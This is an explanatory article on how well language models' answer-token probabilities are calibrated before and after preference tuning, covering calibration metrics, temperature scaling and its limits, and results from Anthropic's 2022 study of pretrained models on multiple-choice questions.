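# Calibration of token probabilities in pretrained and preference-tuned language models

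## What calibration means and how it is read from answer tokens

A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Such estimates are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Researchers usually test a language model's calibration by giving it many multiple-choice questions, recording the probability it assigns to its top option on each one, and comparing those probabilities with how often the top option is correct.

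Most models that the public uses are trained in two broad phases. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, which produces a pretrained model (or base model). They then tune it towards responses that people prefer, which makes it more like a chatbot. Experiments since 2022 have mostly found that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on exam questions and that preference-tuned models are overconfident. It is less clear how much tuning changes the underlying predictions. It may only make the probabilities too extreme, in which case dividing the model's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, should correct them. Or it may alter the predictions in ways that no temperature can reverse.

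### How a language model arrives at a probability

Language models work in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

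Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as likely. So fairly small changes in the logits can turn a spread-out distribution into one that puts nearly all its probability on a single token.

Pretraining adjusts the network to raise the log probability of whichever token came next in the corpus. If a context is followed by "B" 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "B" a probability of 0.7, so the pretraining objective favours probabilities that match frequencies.

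Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps that loss but trains the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses, and it computes the loss on the response tokens.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next, and its objective is of a different kind. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model r that gives each response a number. They fit it so that the difference between two rewards predicts which response people choose. The language model then trains to produce responses with high reward while staying near its starting point. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the standard objective as

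$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the model π_θ, and π_ref is the reference model, typically the one that SFT produced. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the tuned model's distribution has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Nothing in this expression compares a probability with a frequency.

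Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The paper that introduced it, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on the preference pairs directly with a cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

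Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the model of human choices removes the reward. The resulting loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

The same formula shows roughly how preference tuning could disturb calibration. Suppose the response is a single letter, the reference model gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.4, and the reward for B is higher by 1. With β at 0.5, the odds of B grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.92. This increase comes entirely from the reward margin and β, not from any new information about the question. Actual preference data consist mostly of longer responses, so the example illustrates a mechanism but gives little indication of the size of the effect.

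### From answer letters to a confidence

To measure a model's confidence, researchers need a question whose possible answers they can list. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a format that has since become common. The prompt gives the question, then the options under the labels (A), (B), (C) and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The labels let a single token represent each option. In free text, a model would split its probability among many phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

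Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives A a probability of 0.06, B 0.42, C 0.09 and D 0.03. These sum to 0.60. The other 0.40 goes to tokens that begin other kinds of response, such as "The" or "Let". Dividing each letter's probability by 0.60 gives 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, so the model's answer is B and its confidence is 0.70. Applying the softmax to only the logits of the four letters gives the same result. With four options, the confidence cannot fall below 0.25.

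A true/false question works the same way, with two labels. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the proposed answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of each label. If (A) has probability 0.48 and (B) has 0.12, renormalizing gives a probability of 0.8 that the proposed answer is true, so the model's answer is "True" with confidence 0.8. If the figures were reversed, its answer would be "False" with the same confidence. They built such a test from an existing exam by using each question's correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so half of the proposed answers were true.

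Renormalizing can change which model appears better calibrated. Without it, the confidence in B in the four-option example would be 0.42, far lower than when B is compared only with A, C and D. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in pretrained versions of Meta's open Llama models. When the prompt contained no worked examples, these models put little total probability on the answer letters, so they looked underconfident.

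Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured how the prompt affects the probability models place on the four answer letters. Under a prompt that opened with detailed instructions, the letters received an average of 0.24 of the probability from pretrained models and 0.99 from instruction-tuned models. Under a barer prompt that ended with "The correct answer is", they received 0.59 from the pretrained models and 0.36 from the tuned ones. The missing probability depended mostly on whether the model had picked up the answer format, although the researchers had thought it might express general uncertainty about the question. They concluded that raw letter probabilities give a misleading picture of calibration. Renormalized probabilities seem clearly better for comparing models before and after tuning, though they too become fragile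 when the letters have almost no probability. One pretrained model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, so rarely had a letter among its 20 most likely tokens that Müller and colleagues had to leave it out of this test.

Confidence in this sense differs from the confidence a model states in words. If a user asks a chatbot how sure it is and it replies "90%", that figure is generated text, and it may follow an answer whose letter had a probability of 0.6 or of 0.999. Tuning can affect the stated figure and the token probability differently, so a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other. The true/false format falls between the two when the proposed answer is the model's own, because the prompt asks the model to judge that answer but the researcher reads the result from token probabilities.

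### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Researchers can't test this for every p with a finite set of questions, because very few answers will have exactly the same confidence, so they sort the answers into bins of similar confidence.

A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the fraction of right answers on the vertical one. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

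$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

N is the number of answers, B is the number of bins, and n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The accuracy and average confidence in that bin are acc_b and conf_b. ECE is the average distance of the bins from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 42 of the first group are right, the accuracy is 0.7 and the gap is 0.2. If 24 of the second group are right, the accuracy is 0.6 and there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The model is overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, and all of the error comes from the answers given with confidence 0.9.

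The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right instead of 24, this group would be underconfident by 0.15 and the ECE would be 0.18. But if all 100 answers were then put into a single bin, the two errors would partly cancel: the average confidence would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.72, and the ECE only 0.06. Very narrow bins can instead inflate the ECE, because each holds few answers. If a bin holds ten answers with confidence 0.7 from a perfectly calibrated model, chance alone will put its accuracy about 0.11 away from 0.7 on average, and the formula counts this as miscalibration. With a thousand answers in the bin, the average difference is about 0.01. Bins can also cover equal ranges of confidence or hold equal numbers of answers. Equal ranges leave some bins almost empty if the model is nearly always sure, while equal numbers can put rather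 different confidences in the same bin.

ECE also depends on which probabilities go into the bins. Kadavath and colleagues drew their diagrams from the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, but computed ECE from the top option only, using ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. They note that the top-option version gives the larger error. Suppose a model choosing among four options gives its top option a probability of 0.9, and that option is right 70% of the time. The other three share a probability of 0.1 and together are right 30% of the time, so each is off by about 0.07 on average. The average error over all four options is 0.1, half the 0.2 for the top option alone. An ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.10 in another may therefore describe much the same behaviour, so comparisons are safest within a single study that computes ECE the same way for every model.

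### What the other scores add

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidences don't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. In the 100-answer example, the model was right 66 times, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.66 would produce an ECE of zero. Müller and colleagues warn that if a tuned model's scores collapse into a narrow range near its accuracy, the ECE can look fine even though the confidences carry almost no information.

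The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model that gives 0.5 to every true/false question scores 0.25. The score penalizes both miscalibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it can be computed without sorting answers into bins.

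Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On a multiple-choice question, p is normally the probability of the correct option, so log loss is the pretraining loss applied to the answer letter. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer, the log loss is about 4.6 at confidence 0.99 and about 9.2 at 0.9999, while the Brier penalty for a single answer never exceeds 1. A few very confident errors can therefore account for most of a model's log loss while barely changing its ECE.

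AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can be very overconfident and still have a high AUROC.

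The table applies all four to the 100 answers, treating each answer as either right or wrong. The second row replaces the confidence of 0.9 with 0.7, the fraction of those answers that were right, and the third row gives every answer a confidence of 0.66.

| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.728 | 0.55 |
| Corrected to 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.636 | 0.55 |
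| 0.66 for every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.50 |

The correction eliminates the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. The second and third rows have the same ECE. Their Brier scores and log losses differ only slightly, because these confidences were never very informative. If preference tuning only inflates a model's confidence, its effect should resemble the change from the second row to the first. A marked fall in AUROC would suggest that tuning had damaged information about which answers are right.

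Differences in accuracy complicate comparisons of calibration between models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and is right a fraction a of the time. If it is overconfident, its ECE is q − a, so a more accurate model with the same confidence gets a better ECE. In their experiments, rankings of models by ECE or Brier score often reversed once they controlled for accuracy. By definition, the less accurate model does seem worse calibrated, since its confidence is just as high but it is right less often. But a rise in ECE after tuning can come from higher confidence, lower accuracy or both, so a study needs to report accuracy alongside ECE for a reader to tell which.

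### Calibration and the idea of a model as a predictor

To decide which of a model's answers to discard or double-check, users need its confidences to match how often those answers are correct. The comparison between pretrained and tuned models also bears on an AI safety proposal. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) suggest treating large language models as predictive models of the world and getting useful work from them by conditioning. A prompt supplies observations, and the model predicts what would follow in a world where they occurred, such as what a careful human researcher would write next. They regard this as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such models.

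The approach relies on the model's probabilities. If a model assigns probability 0.95 to a continuation that the real process would produce 60% of the time, its samples misrepresent that process. Nobody can check this directly for long documents in hypothetical worlds, but researchers can measure calibration on exam questions, which is a small part of the same property.

This evidence is imperfect, partly because a model can get a low ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. An answer key also records what is true, whereas pretraining teaches a model what people write. A model that accurately predicted a widespread misconception would therefore look overconfident against the key. Kadavath and colleagues say that their analysis does not separate what is true from what people write.

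Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a preference-tuned model is still a predictive model. Under their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", it acts as though it had conditioned the pretrained distribution on some further observation. In support, they cite a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approaches an approximate Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The exponential formula in the derivation of DPO describes the same update. This does not guarantee calibration, however. An update on a real observation should leave a good forecaster calibrated, but a reward margin may reflect the raters' taste, and it still enters the formula as evidence. The step from 0.6 to 0.92 in the example above was an update of this kind.

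Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect tuned models to concentrate their probability on fewer responses. The pretraining loss heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something that people do write. RLHF mainly penalizes it for producing text that people would not approve of, and a model can avoid that penalty by putting most of its probability on one acceptable response.

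One open problem on their list is how much of the original pretrained distribution can be recovered from an RLHF model. They would count easy recovery as some evidence that tuning had left the distribution largely intact. Restoring calibration with a single temperature would be an easy but rather narrow example, since it concerns only a few answer tokens. If a single temperature failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the information might still be in the network but require more than one parameter to recover.

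## What a temperature can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 shrinks the gaps between them and spreads the probability more evenly. As T grows without limit, the probability of each of k options approaches 1/k. A T below 1 concentrates the probability, and near zero the top option gets almost all of it. The logits stay in the same order at every positive T, so the top option doesn't change. The model gives the same answers with the same accuracy, and only its confidence changes.

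Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizing, so a temperature can reverse sharpening. Suppose a pretrained model gives four options the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and tuning raises each to the power 2.5 and renormalizes, giving about 0.75, 0.21, 0.04 and 0.002. The model's confidence has risen from 0.50 to 0.75, although tuning has added no information about the question. Setting T = 2.5 recovers the original probabilities exactly.

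*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses "sharpening" more broadly, for any process that shifts a model towards responses that already score highly under its own measure of certainty. The narrower sense, in which the probabilities for every question are raised to the same power, is the useful one here because a single temperature can undo only that change.

### How researchers fit T

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought temperature scaling into the study of calibration. The method keeps the network fixed and uses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labeled examples. This convex problem has one parameter, so a simple search finds the best T in a fraction of a second.

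Guo and colleagues also show that, at the best T, the average logit of the correct options equals the average logit expected under the rescaled probabilities. The average entropy of the rescaled predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, therefore equals their log loss. The fit matches the model's overall uncertainty to its overall rate of error, but it does not guarantee a match at each level of confidence.

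Suppose the 100 answers from the previous section came from true/false questions, with 60 answers at confidence 0.9 (70% right) and 40 at 0.6 (60% right). The best T is about 2.5. It lowers the two confidences to 0.71 and 0.54, which reduces the log loss from 0.728 to 0.639 and the ECE from 0.12 to 0.03. Some error remains because the answers at 0.9 needed a T of 2.6, while those at 0.6 needed no correction.

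Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which fits a single number, on a 110-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, it cut the network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tested two more flexible corrections. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a full matrix of weights and b adds a separate offset for each category. Vector scaling restricts W to one multiplier per category. Matrix scaling had thousands of parameters to fit on a small held-out set, and it raised the ECE to 25.5%. The fitted multipliers in vector scaling were nearly the same for every category, so it did about as well as a single temperature.

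The researchers tested these networks on the task they were trained to do, but a chat model isn't trained directly to answer exam questions. Their result makes a single temperature a sensible first correction to try on a chat model, but gives little reason to expect it to be enough. More flexible corrections are also practical with only four answer letters, because vector scaling needs eight parameters and matrix scaling needs 20.

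### Three changes that one temperature cannot undo

Tuning might sharpen some subjects more than others. Suppose a pretrained model answers true/false questions in history and mathematics, always with confidence 0.70, and is right 70% of the time in both. Tuning then raises the probabilities to the power 1.5 in history and to the power 4 in mathematics, so the confidences become 0.78 and 0.97. A T of 1.5 repairs history and a T of 4 repairs mathematics. If researchers pool equal numbers of questions from both, the best T is about 3.3, which leaves the model underconfident in history, at 0.60, and overconfident in mathematics, at 0.74. The same can happen between individual questions, but it is harder to notice because nobody can fit a reliable temperature to one question.

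Tuning might also change which option is most likely. Suppose the pretrained model gives A 0.50 and B 0.30, as in the first example, and the tuned model gives A 0.21 and B 0.75, with C and D at 0.04 and 0.002. No temperature can make A the most likely option again. The T that brings the tuned distribution closest to the original, measured by KL divergence, is about 3.3, and it leaves A at 0.30 and B at 0.44.

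Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use pretrained models to calibrate tuned ones without an answer key. They choose the temperature T that brings the tuned model's distribution closest to the pretrained model's. Questions on which the two models disagree generally push the fitted T up, so they leave those questions out of the fit. They state that the best T for a question with k options is infinite when the pretrained model gives the tuned model's answer a probability below 1/k. This is right for two options. If the pretrained model gives "True" 0.7 and the tuned model gives "False" 0.9, the closest the tuned model can come is 0.5 each, which requires an infinite T. With four options it isn't always right, because the pretrained model may put most of its probability on the tuned model's close second choice, and then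 a finite T fits better.

Tuning can improve the answers it changes. Suppose it changes the answer to 20% of the questions, and accuracy on those questions rises from 30% to 50%. If the tuned model kept the confidences of a calibrated pretrained model, it would be underconfident by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, averaged over all questions. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that copying a calibrated model's confidence leaves an error when the two models' answers differ in accuracy.

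The third change is a bias towards one letter. Suppose a pretrained model gives A 0.70 on one true/false question and B 0.70 on another, and is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. Tuning doubles the odds of A everywhere, perhaps because responses beginning with A did well in training. A rises to 0.82 on the first question, and B falls to 0.54 on the second. The model is now overconfident when it answers A and underconfident when it answers B. The first kind of question needs a T of 1.8 and the second needs 0.18. The best compromise is about 1.65, which leaves confidences of 0.72 and 0.52. Subtracting 0.69 from the logit of A repairs both kinds of question. Matrix and vector scaling include this sort of offset, but temperature scaling does not. A stronger bias would also change some of the model's answers.

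### When preference tuning would be pure sharpening

As the previous section noted, the best solution of the RLHF objective is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by the normalizing constant Z. To see why, call this distribution π*. The KL divergence in the objective is the expected value of log π − log π_ref. Putting that into the objective and collecting the terms gives, for any candidate distribution π,

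$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Taking logarithms shows what tuning does to the scores of the options:

$$\log \pi^* = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r}{\beta} - \log Z$$

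Under pure sharpening, log π* would instead be γ log π_ref plus a constant, where γ is the power. The two expressions agree only if the reward is linear in the reference model's log probability, r = a log p + c, with a above zero. The power is then 1 + a/β, and a temperature of T = 1 + a/β undoes the sharpening. The constant c can differ between questions because it cancels when the probabilities are renormalized, but a must be the same for all of them. To get the power of 2.5 in the first example, a would have to be 1.5 times β. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the case where the reward is the model's own log probability, so a is 1.

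Even a reward that rises with the pretrained model's probability p can change the distribution in a way that no single temperature reverses. Suppose the reward is proportional to p, with r/β = 4p. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for options A to D become about 0.74, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.01. The options keep their order and the result resembles sharpening, but restoring the ratio of A to B requires a T of 2.6, and restoring the ratio of C to D requires 1.4. A T of about 2.2 returns A to 0.50 but leaves B at 0.27 and D at 0.08. The right T also varies between questions. On a true/false question, it is 3.0 if the pretrained model's confidence was 0.60, 2.5 if it was 0.90, and 1.9 if it was 0.99.

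A reward that favours the top answer by a fixed margin fails in the same way. With a margin of 1 and β at 0.5, undoing the change takes a T of 5.9 on a true/false question whose top answer started at 0.60, but only 1.9 on one whose top answer started at 0.90. So exact sharpening needs a rather special reward, and most rewards that favour the model's existing answers would only roughly approximate it.

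Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a penalty on moving away from the reference, the best solution puts all probability on whichever response has the highest reward. Every other response then has a probability of exactly zero, which no finite temperature can change. Tuned models can come close to this on some prompts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the task was to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some of these prompts the gap between logits exceeded 14, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. If the pretrained model had preferred that option by 1.5 to 1, sharpening would have had to raise its probabilities to a power of about 35 to produce such a gap.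 The same power is unlikely to have applied to every question, since it would turn almost any slight preference into near certainty.

Actual training may not reach the ideal solution. Hubinger and colleagues observe that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance, and a model whose training stops early need not satisfy the formula. Preference data also usually aren't exam questions, so the effect on the probabilities of the answer letters depends partly on how training on other text generalizes.

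When the answer letter is only the start of a response, the reward applies to the whole response. Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening whole responses differs from sharpening each token. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with A or B. After A it always writes the same explanation, and after B it picks one of four explanations with equal probability. The response beginning with A has probability 0.5, and each of the four beginning with B has 0.125. Squaring these probabilities and renormalizing raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8. A temperature of 2 on the letter lowers it only to 0.67. Tomihari and Sato derive the general rule that sharpening whole responses favours first tokens with less varied continuations. A test on the answer letter could therefore find a change in the predictions even if tuning had perfectly sharpened the distribution over whole responses.

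### Do raters reward typical text?

There is some evidence that the reward contains a term of the required kind. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar and predictable text, and that preference data inherit this taste. They model the reward as the true usefulness of a response plus α times its log probability under a pretrained model. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal solution gives

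$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first factor is pure sharpening, with α corresponding to a above. The second factor is constant among equally useful responses, so only the sharpening remains.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when the probabilities came from the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 when they came from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. As the difference in probability increased from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, the chance that a response was rated the more helpful of its pair rose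 by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of α were slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

They also used five pretrained models to score 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. However, one of these datasets doesn't record human taste, since its ratings came from GPT-4.

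This is fairly credible evidence of a bias towards typical text, but weaker evidence of its exact form. The regression assumes that the effect is linear in log probability and doesn't test other shapes. It also uses the average log probability per token, whereas the formula needs the total for the whole response, so the estimates of α can't be substituted directly into 1 + α/β. Even if they could, the power would depend heavily on β. With α at 0.57, it would be 2.1 if β were 0.5 and 6.7 if β were 0.1. Typical responses might also be better in ways that the correctness ratings don't measure, such as clarity.

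On exam questions, by contrast, the options are not equally useful, because only one is right. A rater or reward model that recognizes the right option will favour it, however improbable it was before tuning. Tuning on that preference adds information to the model and can change its answers, which no temperature will reverse. If the raters can't tell which option is right, the options earn about the same reward for usefulness, and typicality may decide which one is favoured. Tuning might therefore resemble sharpening more closely on questions that are hard for the raters, though the HelpSteer analysis doesn't test this.

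The formula also describes a change from the reference model, usually the SFT model, so even a perfect temperature would recover the SFT model's probabilities, not the pretrained model's. SFT may itself have sharpened or flattened the pretrained model's probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can leave outputs either too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. When researchers can compare only a pretrained model with a finished chat model, they measure the combined effect of SFT and preference tuning.

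### Five tests for mere sharpening

If tuning only sharpened a model's token probabilities, several predictions should all hold. The table lists them and the main way each result could mislead.

| Test | What pure sharpening predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error left after fitting T | ECE no higher than the pretrained model's with its own best T | Uninformative confidences can also have a low ECE |
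| The same T across tasks | Tuning multiplies the best T by the same factor on every task | Small tasks give noisy estimates of T |
| Top answers | No question gets a new top answer | Near-ties can flip with small changes to the prompt |
| Log loss after rescaling | Equal to the pretrained model's with its own best T | Gains on some questions can offset losses on others |
| Match question by question | Every option returns to its original probability | Different prompts for the two models change the probabilities by themselves |

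The pretrained model needs its own fitted temperature because it may not be perfectly calibrated. If its best T is 1.2 and tuning raises its probabilities to the power 2.5, the tuned model's best T will be 3.0. Fitting T only to the tuned model doesn't show how much of the 3.0 came from tuning. If the pretrained model's best T varies between subjects, the tuned model's will too, even under pure sharpening, but the ratio of the two should stay constant.

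The most demanding test compares the two models question by question. One way to do this is to take two options on each question and plot the tuned model's logit difference against the pretrained model's. Pure sharpening puts all the points on one straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the power. If tuning sharpened different subjects by different amounts, the points fall on lines of different slopes. If every difference is A minus B, a bias towards A moves the line up or down. Where the two models prefer different options, the differences have opposite signs. The average KL divergence between the pretrained distribution and the rescaled one measures the overall mismatch. Luo and colleagues choose T by minimizing this divergence, but their full method computes it only on questions where the two models agree. That makes sense for calibrating a chat model, but a study of what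 tuning changed would need to include the other questions.

Failing one of these tests doesn't mean that tuning did harm. If tuning corrected some of a model's mistakes, the model would fail three of them, because it would have new top answers, different probabilities and probably a lower log loss. Harm would show up as a higher log loss after rescaling, or as lower accuracy.

AUROC is a useful addition, but it needs care when questions have more than two options. On true/false questions, a temperature can't change the order of the confidences, so sharpening leaves AUROC unchanged. With four options, sharpening can change the order without losing any information. For example, if one question has probabilities 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 and another has 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17, the first has the higher confidence, but after squaring and renormalizing, the confidences are 0.52 and 0.72. A modest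 change in AUROC on a four-option exam could therefore come from sharpening alone, so it is safer to compare the models after rescaling.

### Calibrated but uninformative predictors

A low ECE after rescaling doesn't show that tuning merely sharpened the model. For example, a pretrained model might answer 100 true/false questions, getting 45 of 50 right at a confidence of 0.9 and 25 of 50 right at a confidence of 0.5. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an accuracy of 70%. If tuning leaves the answers unchanged but raises every confidence to 0.99, a temperature of 5.4 lowers them all to 0.70, and the ECE returns to zero.

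The rescaled model always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time, so its confidence no longer helps anyone decide which answers to check. The pretrained model's confidence did separate questions it could answer from questions on which it was guessing. The top answers haven't changed, so the test of top answers misses the damage too. But log loss rises from 0.51 for the pretrained model to 0.61 after rescaling, and AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.50. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*: a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question has an ECE of zero and an accuracy no better than chance.

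Log loss detects the problem because it has two parts, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best possible adjustment of the probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, and it is lower when the predictions carry more information about the answers. The paper estimates refinement error as the log loss after temperature scaling, and calibration error as the amount by which scaling reduces the loss. In the example, tuning raised refinement error by 0.10, and temperature scaling couldn't reverse that increase.

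*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that temperature scaling preserves refinement when there are two options, so any fall in log loss comes entirely from better calibration. The remaining loss is harder to interpret because a temperature isn't always the best adjustment. In the example of the bias towards A, no information has been lost, but the log loss stays too high after temperature scaling, and an offset for A removes the excess. If a tuned model still has a high log loss after temperature scaling, vector scaling is therefore worth trying before concluding that the information is gone.

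A model can be very confident on every question and still retain information about which answers are more likely to be right. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 look almost the same, and an ECE computed with ten equal-width bins puts them in the same bin. With a T of 5, they become 0.80 and 0.86. If the answers given 0.9999 are right more often than those given 0.999, the tuned model has kept some of its ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and a temperature makes this visible again.

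## Anthropic's 2022 models and a temperature of 2.5

In July 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published what appears to be the first direct test of whether a single temperature can fix the calibration of a preference-tuned language model. They called it a quick experiment, and it fills one paragraph and one figure of a long paper. Most of the paper is about pretrained models. Those results provide a baseline for the tuned model and show how much a pretrained model's calibration depends on the form of the question.

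### Pretrained models on lettered questions

The team tested four pretrained models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models, and from four other sets. MMLU covers many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts, and LogiQA tests reading comprehension that requires logical reasoning.

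With lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated on all of these, including LogiQA, which was difficult for language models. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its ECE. Larger models had been known to do worse on TruthfulQA, but this pattern disappeared when the models were given the options before choosing.

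Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt contained worked examples (few-shot prompting). The researchers drew these examples at random from the test itself, from the same task as the question for BIG-Bench and from any subject for MMLU. Calibration was typically good even without examples, though it was fairly poor on some tasks with many questions.

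Calibration also depended on how the options were presented. It was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, where the options have no letters and the model has to write out its whole answer. Adding worked examples or letters to a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so some of the difference in calibration between a pretrained and a tuned model may come from a prompt that suits one of them better.

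### "None of the above" and true/false questions

Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option, (D), with "none of the above" in every MMLU question. Accuracy fell considerably, and the probabilities for (D) became much worse calibrated. Even the 52B model was biased against choosing the new option. The bias persisted with five worked examples and with 20, which the researchers found particularly surprising.

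They had made the edit because ordinary multiple choice requires only a comparison. Suppose a model gives (D) a probability of 0.70 and each of the other options 0.10. It may do so because the text of (D) seems seven times as plausible as each of the others, without any assessment of whether the others are false. Once "none of the above" replaces that text, a correct answer requires rejecting (A), (B) and (C) outright. If the new (D) gets only a seventh of its former weight, all four options end up at 0.25, even though the model's knowledge of the subject hasn't changed.

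Removing an option may also have made some questions ambiguous, but the team thought the edit sensible for the vast majority of MMLU. It is unclear why the bias persisted despite 20 examples. Like the bias towards one letter in the previous section, it can't be removed by a temperature, though an offset for (D) might reduce it. A pretrained model can therefore have this kind of error before any preference tuning.

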